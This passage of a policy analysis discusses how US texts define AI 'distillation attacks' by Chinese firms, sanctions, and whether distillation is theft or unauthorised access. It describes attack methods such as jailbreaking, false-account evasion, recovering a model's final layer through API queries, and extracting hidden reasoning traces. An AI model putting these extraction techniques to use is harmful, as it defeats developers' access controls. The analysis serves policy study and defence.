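A second argument is that the copied capability could be misused. American developers try to stop people from using their models to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a student model trained on those models' answers probably won't retain the protections. The capability may also reach the Chinese military. CNAS gives the example of Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. This is evidence that the military uses commercial Chinese AI, but not that the skills it uses came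 from an American model, which nobody outside DeepSeek can easily check.

The gains from distillation can also spread. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so other Chinese developers can use those models to learn what the companies distilled from American ones, without contacting an American server. As with stolen weights, the threat of sanctions would have to deter companies beforehand, because sanctions imposed after the weights are published would come too late to stop the spread.

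Supporters think that companies can't create such a threat by themselves. An American developer can close a false account, but the intermediaries that sell access in China expect this. CNAS found that one of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" alongside its other operating expenses. Account closures therefore add only a small cost to distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly argues that the developers behind the distillation presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, and went ahead because any penalty was trivial compared with what they expected to gain.

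Distillation may be illegal even without a break-in. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials to gain access could be wire fraud, and could violate the main US law against unauthorised use of computers. On this view, a distiller resembles someone who enters a members-only archive with a forged card and photographs everything. The visitor may have paid the entrance fee, but the archive had decided not to admit them. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude commercially in China.

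One objection is that American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Just Security concedes much of this but argues that it is beside the point. Authors who think an American company has infringed their copyright can sue it in an American court. The government's reason to act is to keep advanced capabilities out of the Chinese military, and that reason holds whether or not the companies it protects behaved well.

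If the reason for acting against distillation is national security, the red line has to depend partly on who ends up with the capability, and a breach of contract between two companies isn't enough to cross it.

### What counts as an attack in the three main texts

NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes industrial-scale distillation but does not define it legally. ANI's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reproduces its main passages. The memorandum describes "deliberate", "industrial-scale" and "coordinated" campaigns by "foreign entities, principally based in China" to "systematically extract capabilities" from American models. According to the memorandum, the campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaking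 (wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

That description is narrow. "Deliberate" excludes a developer whose training data happened to include ChatGPT output that people had posted online. "Coordinated" and "industrial-scale" exclude a lone researcher, and the mention of proxy accounts excludes a customer who queries the model openly. The memorandum also acknowledges that distillation has legitimate uses and that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

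Critics still find the memorandum too broad. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that it treats learning from a model's outputs as copying the model's innovations. The objection has some force, but it applies more to the memorandum's rhetoric than to the conduct it lists. The memorandum is also vague about consequences. The administration promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

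A legal definition appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the bill known as H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It would punish a "model extraction attack", meaning the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The model must belong to an American owner who keeps the weights private. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

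- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Only one of the three has to apply, so the bill doesn't require deception. A foreign company that used its real name and trained on the answers in breach of the terms would meet the definition. The bill also doesn't require any particular scale. The number of queries matters only as evidence of purpose, along with their timing, their concentration on particular capabilities, the use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule.

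The requirement of foreign control is also weaker than it first appears. The bill would apply to an "entity of concern", and as introduced, it includes in that term any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. Read literally, this would cover a Toronto start-up that carried out such an attack, even if it had no link to a country of concern such as China or Russia. CNAS describes an entity of concern as one that has such a link, which may well be what the drafters had in mind.

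Despite its title, the bill probably would not cover a spy who broke in and copied the weights file. The statement of purpose mentions weights, but the definition is about "querying", and someone who has the file does not need to query the owner's servers.

A third definition, from CNAS, describes adversarial distillation as "extraction of AI model capabilities at scale through unauthorized access" to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. In a note, CNAS says it wrote "at scale" to exclude minor violations. It kept "unauthorized access" general, with false credentials as one of several examples, so that the definition would still apply when distillers changed their methods. It included the foreign adversary to keep the focus on national security.

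| | NSTM-4 | H.R. 8283, as introduced | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | "Industrial-scale", with no number | Not required, but volume is evidence of purpose | "At scale", with no number |
| Deception | Proxy accounts and jailbreaking | Sufficient but not necessary; a breach of terms is enough | One form of unauthorised access |
| Foreign control | Foreign entities, mostly in China | Any foreign person who carries out an attack | A foreign adversary, or entities under its jurisdiction or direction |
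| Purpose | To extract capabilities | To replicate, develop, train or improve another model | To develop models for the adversary or those entities |

If Anthropic is right about MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, they would count under all three, but the same questions would count under none if an American company had used them to distil another American company's model. Elon Musk has testified that AI companies generally distil each other, so whether the company is foreign largely determines which distillation counts.

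The Shanghai Jiao Tong paper is harder to classify. The researchers used five thousand answers, which is hardly an industrial quantity, so NSTM-4 and the CNAS definition probably would not cover them. Under the House bill, they could count as attackers if they had evaded an access restriction or broken a term that bans training on outputs. A foreign developer that openly broke the terms on a huge scale would fall under the bill and arguably under the CNAS definition, which counts evasion of a contractual control as unauthorised access. Such a developer would not match the NSTM-4 description, which involves concealment.

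None of the three texts requires proof that the Chinese government directed the distillation. Every company in China is under Chinese jurisdiction, so a purely commercial campaign would qualify. Retaliation for stolen weights would naturally target the state whose spies took them, but a red line at distillation threatens companies, so the accuser does not have to prove state direction, the hardest part of attribution. The penalties can also be milder, which makes the threat more credible.

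IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a follow-up to the March memo with the same main title, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In May the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost about $35 million through 2031. Huizenga then proposed adding the whole text to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, when, as MeriTalk reported, the Senate was still stuck on its own version. The theft bill had evidently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, hoping it would give American developers more time to make their models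 safe.

### How many questions are too many

No one who talks about "industrial-scale" distillation has said how large a campaign has to be to qualify. Among the campaigns they cite, Google's involved 100,000 prompts, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million. It also isn't obvious what to count, because one exchange may be a short question or an hour of automated programming. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom CNAS cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens.

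Anthropic answers that an attack is identified by its pattern. For example, anyone might send a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning. But few ordinary customers would send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The answers to those prompts would also be just what a developer needs for training.

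The House bill similarly directs officials to infer purpose from the totality of the circumstances. In its March memo, IAPS also uses intent to distinguish distillation attacks from legitimate use. Attackers intend to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms, without making a comparable investment.

A published limit would also be easy to evade. If it were a million exchanges, a developer could stop at 900,000, or buy the rest through another intermediary or cloud company. Enforcers would have to add up records that competing companies are reluctant to share, partly because their lawyers worry about antitrust law.

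These answers explain how to recognise a campaign afterwards. They are less helpful to a Chinese developer that wants to know in advance what it may do, and a threat can only change its behaviour if it knows how to avoid the penalty. The deception element makes the rule easier to follow, because if all use of false accounts to collect training data is banned, a developer doesn't need to know how many would be too many. Officials then need scale only to decide which violations are serious enough to be worth a confrontation.

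This works only if the test requires deception, but under the House bill a breach of the terms of service is enough. Those terms are private contracts that differ from company to company, and a company can change its own whenever it likes, so a new clause on OpenAI's website could alter which foreign companies risk federal sanctions. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. That would be a considerably better red line, because it would exclude the start-up in Toronto that misread a contract while still covering everything that Anthropic alleged against the three developers.

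### Penalties in stages

The Just Security plan, by an author at the Law Reform Institute, moves from the Entity List to a sanctions programme under emergency powers and then to full blocking sanctions. It is meant more to change the laboratories' conduct than to punish them. If the government imposed the heaviest sanctions at once, it would provoke retaliation and have nothing left to threaten. To get relief at any stage, a laboratory would have to make a verifiable commitment to end its campaigns and dismantle the network of false accounts.

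The Commerce Department could take the first step quickly. It already listed the developer Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. But this step might achieve little. According to the September advisory, Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. The case doesn't show whether the threat of listing would deter distillation, because Zhipu was listed for something else. But it illustrates a gap that CNAS identifies. The department does not currently treat answers from an API as a controlled item, so an American company may still be allowed to serve a listed developer.

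The second step is meant to close such gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows a president who has declared a national emergency to restrict dealings with foreigners. An existing order under that law covers some theft by computer, but its only penalty is full blocking, so the plan calls for a new order that also allows milder penalties. In the last stage, foreign cloud companies that kept serving a sanctioned laboratory would risk sanctions themselves.

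CNAS also proposes escalating sanctions, but would start with the intermediaries. It would impose full blocking sanctions on them while barring American companies from providing services to the Chinese developers, and would block the developers only if they continued. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to an explicit red line, because it calls for the State Department to tell Beijing and the named companies exactly which conduct would lead to sanctions and what would make them more severe.

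Sanctions would also burden American businesses. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers had ties to a listed laboratory, and businesses that had built products on a Chinese developer's free models could face legal difficulty.

### Whether sanctions should be automatic

The House bill allows the president to block an offender's property but doesn't require it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by the same author as the staged plan, defends this discretion because it lets the president delay a sanction, make it depend on what the laboratory does next, or use it in negotiations. If the law required sanctions as soon as officials identified an attacker, the president would lose these options, and the laboratory would have less reason to stop because stopping would not spare it the penalty.

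IAPS prefers to use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. Once the president identifies a foreign person who knowingly took part in a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens national security, the president must impose at least five of the act's twelve listed sanctions. The government first used the act in February 2026. A large collection of a model's answers may not count as a trade secret, and IAPS admits that treating it as one would be a novel interpretation. In its follow-up memo, IAPS therefore asks Congress to specify in the House bill that extraction attacks are trade secret theft.

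Discretion over sanctions gives a president more to bargain with, but the president might trade them for concessions unrelated to distillation. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which would have made it harder for laboratories to evade the restrictions through new subsidiaries. It then suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. After seeing this, a laboratory could reasonably expect any future sanction to be negotiated alongside soybeans and rare earths, and might keep distilling in the meantime. An automatic penalty would give the president less flexibility but would be harder to trade away.

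The bill partly addresses this problem. Officials would have to investigate, report to Congress and publish a list of attackers, whatever the president decided about sanctions. A committee of officials would also have to vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, although it could vote no. The vote would cover only attacks after the first official assessment, so a laboratory that stopped in time could avoid it. Congress and the public could see which companies the government had identified and whether it had acted against them. The executive branch could already have listed offenders without the bill, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October 2026 it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

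## The case that distillation is not theft and that the line belongs at unauthorised access

The House bill has "theft" in its title, and IAPS wants Congress to go further and define a distillation campaign as trade secret theft. Sokhansanj, in a July 2026 commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this misdescribes what distillers do. They send prompts and read the answers, and they never see the weights or the source code. Calling this theft requires identifying the property they took, and US law offers no obvious candidate. Sokhansanj still wants the government to act against mass distillation, but by targeting the use of false accounts rather than learning from a model's answers.

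### What the distiller takes

Copyright is the easiest to rule out. It could plausibly cover a developer's software, but a distiller never receives the software and so can't copy it. The distiller does copy the model's answers, word for word and in large numbers, but US copyright requires a human author, and a model isn't one. Sokhansanj also warns against creating a special right over outputs, because AI companies could then control what other people do with text the companies didn't write.

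Patent law is no better a basis for calling distillation theft. Someone infringes a patent by making or using the invention it covers, and a distiller can train a student model on another model's answers without using any patented method that produced them. The leading American developers haven't claimed otherwise.

Trade secret law raises a harder question, because it protects valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and developers keep a great deal secret. But distillers work mostly from answers that the developer sells to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj thinks the best argument for a trade secret claim is that a distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts learns more about a model than an ordinary customer could. Some distillers have allegedly also used jailbreaks to extract the hidden instructions that steer a model. Sokhansanj replies that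 each output is still the kind a legitimate user could get.

Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July saw no evidence that they had. That assessment looks weaker now. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100, which implies that people had been extracting some.

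The case that comes closest to treating bulk collection as theft is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2020. Compulife let anyone get quotes online from its proprietary database of life insurance premiums, and a competitor allegedly used a program to collect them in bulk. The court let Compulife's trade secret claim proceed, reasoning that someone who gathers enough quotes may acquire a protected part of the database even if no single quote is secret.

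This closely resembles distillation, but Sokhansanj distinguishes the case because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. The point about the database is a good one, because a competitor can rebuild a database by collecting enough quotes but can't recover a model's weights from any number of answers. Still, the student model may behave much like the teacher, so the question is whether a model's behaviour can itself be a trade secret.

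*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour can be a secret even though customers can use the model. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, agrees that copyright doesn't cover outputs and calls "intellectual property theft" a legally dubious description. But Fedasiuk argues that access to a leading model isn't really public, since customers have to log in, pay, and accept limits on how they use it, and that the secret is the pattern of behaviour across millions of conversations, which nobody can extract except at scale.

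*Compulife* gives some support to the argument that a model's behaviour as a whole can be a trade secret. But the behaviour is also the product, so a developer would have to explain how the whole remains secret when it shows pieces of it to millions of customers. A recent lawsuit over jailbreaking included a trade secret claim, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

Whether distillation is called theft matters beyond the dispute with China. Sokhansanj expects that if Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft to impose sanctions, the definition would eventually spread to private lawsuits. An American developer might then use it against an American start-up or a university.

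### A line drawn by how the distiller got in

The alternative is to judge a distiller by how it got access to the model, regardless of what it learned from it. A customer who openly trained a rival model on the answers would have broken a contract, and the developer could close the account or sue. A laboratory that came back under false names after the developer had banned it would have crossed the line.

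Sokhansanj opposes drawing the line at the terms of service, because if every breach counted as theft, the concept of theft would have no limit. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), now draws a similar line. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to use for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the system and his improper purpose didn't change that. A distiller with a valid account could make the same argument about training a rival model.

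Developers often cut off accounts that seem to be collecting training data. A distiller that gets back in through false accounts or proxies is in a different position, because it is getting around a restriction on access. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the CFAA convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials to get past the login on a public state website and extract protected records.

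The comparison is imperfect because the *Cuomo* defendants used other people's credentials, whereas a distiller may open a new account under an invented name and receive a working password for it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court gave using a pseudonym on Facebook as an example of conduct that a broad reading of the law would wrongly make criminal. So a false name may not be enough to make access unauthorised. The case is much stronger against someone the developer has already banned, since that person can hardly claim to have thought they had permission. Sokhansanj says only that such evasion "could" violate the law.

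| Act | Unauthorised access under the CFAA? | What else may apply |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses its real name and trains a rival model on the answers | Probably not | Breach of contract |
| A banned laboratory returns through false accounts | Quite possibly | Breach of contract, wire fraud |
| An employee copies weights that the job entitled them to open | Probably not | Trade secret theft |
| An outsider breaks in and copies the weights | Yes | Trade secret theft |

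Using access as the only test makes it hard to deal with dishonest employees. After *Van Buren*, an insider who copies a file they were allowed to open has probably not broken the hacking law, even if the file contains a whole frontier model. Prosecutors would have to rely on the laws against stealing secrets, as they did with Linwei Ding. A line at unauthorised access suits distillation, where it is doubtful that the distiller has taken any property, but a red line for weights has to mention the weights explicitly so that it covers insiders who were allowed to open them.

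Most of Sokhansanj's programme is defensive. Developers would watch for and close accounts that collect training data, and the government would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share what they find. It could also help them build hacking cases.

Some evidence suggests that better defences work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports early results from Anthropic in October 2026 in which its safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. The automated filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If those results last, a developer can prevent much of the harm without anyone deciding whether distillation is theft. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions, also thinks the developers have the primary responsibility and calls their interfaces "embarrassingly porous".

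### Everybody does it

A simpler reason many people in the industry object to talk of theft is that they distil other companies' models too. The best-known admission is Elon Musk's testimony on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called it perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered about the industry in general, and when the lawyer asked whether that was a yes, he said "Partly." TechRound notes that he later told the court it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. His testimony doesn't show how much xAI took or whether it used accounts in its own name.

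Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI gives more examples in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. The institute's own Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese models with published weights. The terms for closed models generally forbid customers from building competing products with them, but before the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent case in which a developer had restricted a company's accounts. A researcher at the American company Zyphra writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that Zyphra also distils, and suspects that Chinese laboratories do it because it is vastly cheaper than paying people to write training data and gives much of the same quality.

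Lambert doesn't defend what the Chinese companies allegedly did, but would call it jailbreaking or abuse. Lambert fears that if "distillation" becomes the name of an offence, American universities and small companies will avoid Chinese open models because of the legal risk, and that substitutes would take at least six months to build.

Common practice is good evidence that distillation is normal, but it is a weaker defence of the accused companies, because much of it involves open models whose developers let others use them. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot had released that model for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had not offered Claude to Moonshot.

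The industry made its case in an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on 24 July 2026. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the White House had accused it of distilling Fable on 22 July. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, connected the letter to the model, although the signatories mentioned neither Kimi nor China. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

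The letter mostly defends open-weight models. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, a widely used technique, with misappropriation. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. That is close to Sokhansanj's position, though they didn't say which efforts were unlawful. CEPA, a think tank, reported that the companies had rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material, but the letter doesn't address it.

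OpenAI and Google had both complained of distillation attacks but evidently saw no contradiction in signing. Anthropic did not sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that three days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights. Some signatories also had money at stake. DoorDash, for example, gives lower-level work to a Kimi model.

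### Double standards

As soon as Anthropic made its accusations in February, people complained that American developers had themselves trained on other people's work. One Reddit user joked that the tables had turned, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the wider reaction notably sceptical as well. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

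Sokhansanj's version of the charge is about future consequences. Frontier developers have benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. If they could keep learning from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models, a few companies would end up with even more of the technology and the money.

Just Security replies that authors can go to an American court. Fedasiuk adds that these authors got paid, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic. That is a fair reason for a government to step in, but it doesn't show that Moonshot took property. The book case arguably supports drawing the line at unauthorised access. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books. By the same standard, Moonshot would be free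 to learn from Claude's answers but not to use false accounts to get them.

### What the accused say

The Chinese government denies the accusations and defends the practice. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the American claims "utterly groundless" in April, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce gave the first detailed reply on 27 July, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. The ministry said that Chinese models come out very close to the American ones and lead in some capabilities, and took this as evidence of original work. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

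Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the same reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In its introductory note, the center observes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the claim that distillation is widespread makes the denial harder to believe.

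The ministry went further on 9 September, after the NSA, CISA and FBI had published their advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique and accused some American companies of abusing their market position by putting unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions, in their user agreements. Drawing the line at unauthorised access assumes that a developer may decide whom to serve. If Beijing considers it illegitimate to exclude Chinese customers, it is unlikely to accept that evading the exclusion is an offence. Still, the ministry didn't mention the false accounts in either statement. It offered talks and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

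The companies themselves have said less. Alibaba had no comment when Anthropic accused it in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, mocked the White House's claim about Kimi K3. Xia wrote that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot had released K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and launching a frontier model in 15 days.

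The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 from scratch using Fable's answers, but they don't exclude a smaller role for Fable late in training. Fable also existed by 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to it, so 1 July may not have been Moonshot's first opportunity. Xia's joke has no bearing on the earlier campaigns that Anthropic says it traced to Moonshot.

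### Small frauds and large ones

A rule against unauthorised access needs grades of severity, since nobody proposes treating a student who borrows a friend's password like a spy who copies a frontier model. Under the CFAA, simply obtaining information through unauthorised access carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, and up to five years if the offender did it for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. But the heavier grade is so wide that it could apply both to a start-up that got a few thousand dollars' worth of answers through a false account and to the people behind the Alibaba campaign, to which Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges in three months.

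Sokhansanj would also match the response to the harm. Closing accounts and sharing information would come first, followed by lawsuits and prosecutions where the facts support them. Trade secret law would remain available for the theft of real secrets, such as weights. Sanctions are possible, though Sokhansanj doubts they would do much to stop distillation. Stronger measures would have to wait until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, had studied whether distillation passes on dangerous capabilities that open models don't already provide.

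This is sensible policy, but it leaves a gap in deterrence because a laboratory wouldn't know the worst penalty until the study was finished. One of Sokhansanj's reasons for restraint is also weaker now. Anthropic's February report attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which suggested that a leading Chinese developer distilled no more than anyone else. Anthropic has since attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

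Fedasiuk draws nearly the same line but wants a much heavier penalty, sanctions, for crossing it. Like CNAS, Fedasiuk thinks the hacking and wire fraud laws cover the invented identities and evasion software, but also sees such fraud as a national security matter when the victim is a strategic industry. American companies spend billions on research, and a Chinese company that obtains some of the results by fraud can release them for free and take customers around the world. Fedasiuk compares this with steel, solar panels and shipbuilding. The sanctions would apply to "industrial-scale fraud" and not to laboratories that train on the open internet or distil deliberately open models.

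The argument that this is more than a contract dispute seems right, at least for the largest campaigns. A contract claim is of little use against a company that signed up under a false name and is beyond the reach of American courts. The economic part of the argument proves less than it appears to, because a Chinese company that built an equally good model honestly and gave it away would take the same customers. Fedasiuk accepts that protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from competition isn't a national security interest. The government can hold a laboratory responsible only for the advantage it gained by fraud.

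Fedasiuk also wants CAISI or a similar independent body to verify distillation attacks, because the evidence so far has come from the companies that complain of them. The administration hasn't settled on what such a body would have to verify. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Investigators can look for false accounts as evidence of covert access, but the charge of IP theft also depends on what property the distiller took. A laboratory could therefore admit to the accounts and still deny that it had crossed the line.

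A determined laboratory could also avoid false accounts by paying a data-labelling firm in a third country to collect the answers. If the firm has its own honest account, the access is harder to call unauthorised. Fedasiuk expects some laboratories to do this and proposes that the Commerce Department add such intermediaries to the Entity List, as it already does with companies that reship controlled goods. The laboratory could still find another supplier, but probably a slower and more expensive one.

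## Cases that fall between weight theft, stolen methods and distillation

Several practices besides buying answers through a labelling firm are hard to classify, which makes them a good test of the four red lines proposed so far: stolen weights alone, weights and training methods, industrial-scale distillation, and unauthorised access. A threat that depends on how an act is classified will be hard to apply if each side can plausibly classify the act differently.

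### One layer of a model, recovered by asking questions

Distillers normally end up with none of the teacher's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some through an ordinary API. They went after the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes, and W is the final layer, a table of weights with one row for each token. The number h, called the model's width, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. Each set of scores has one entry per token, but it is always a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. After someone has collected about h sets, each new set is a combination of earlier ones, so they can find the width by counting the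 sets collected before this happens. They can also use these sets to recover W, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

The API didn't show complete lists of scores, but some of its features at the time let the researchers reconstruct them. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI had approved the experiment beforehand. It confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The team deleted the data, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive.

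The final layer is a small part of a large model. Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its final layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), a study from three months later, also uses the language of theft, but its "thief models" only learned to imitate commercial models that turn text into numbers for search engines, and contained none of the originals' weights.

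If someone recovers a layer of a model, the developer could call it weight theft, since the layer consists of the model's actual weights. The person who recovered it could answer that they had paid for some queries and done some algebra. A weights-only line, read literally, would apply, but retaliating over a fragment that can't run would be absurd, so the line should refer to the weights of a usable model. A line that includes methods fits this case better, because the model's width is part of its architecture and OpenAI wanted the width kept secret. A distillation line wouldn't apply because nobody trained a student model. A line drawn at unauthorised access wouldn't apply either, provided the account was obtained honestly.

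### Reasoning that the developer meant to hide

A model may need its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, even if the developer hides that reasoning from the customer. To avoid storing the reasoning themselves, developers have sent it to the customer in encrypted form, so the customer holds it but can't read it. The customer's program then returns it with the next request.

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reported that ordinary API users could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by getting a weaker model from the same company to write it out. The companies blocked the method. That month, researchers at the security company Xint found another flaw, in an OpenAI feature that compresses long conversations. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker,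 2026) says that OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Xint team did not report training a model on the reasoning.

By then, people with other motives had also been extracting hidden reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed an operation that had begun in early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence.

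Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, and only four per user. A red line based on volume would probably miss them, although a student model may learn much more from each trace than from an ordinary answer.

The developer could call this the theft of a method because, as Panfilov and colleagues note, hidden reasoning can expose both how a model solves problems and how its developer trained it. The distiller could call it ordinary distillation, since the model wrote the reasoning in response to a customer's prompt and the customer paid for it. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes the same point on behalf of honest users, who need the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

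The case that Sokhansanj made against calling distillation theft doesn't extend to nonpublic reasoning or token-level probabilities, and OpenAI has since dated the extraction of reasoning to July, the month in which Sokhansanj published it. (Carlini's team had also reconstructed the scores behind the token probabilities two years earlier, though with permission.)

A trade secret claim over the reasoning would now be considerably stronger, but it could still fail. OpenAI wrote that the operators "did not break our encryption". The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported in May that customers could reuse the encrypted blocks outside their original conversations. According to Green, the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. A defendant could use this to argue that the companies hadn't made reasonable efforts to keep the reasoning secret.

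A red line against unauthorised access could cover this case if it prohibits bypassing restrictions on information as well as on accounts. No customer could have thought that OpenAI meant them to read an encrypted trace. The weights-only red line wouldn't apply.

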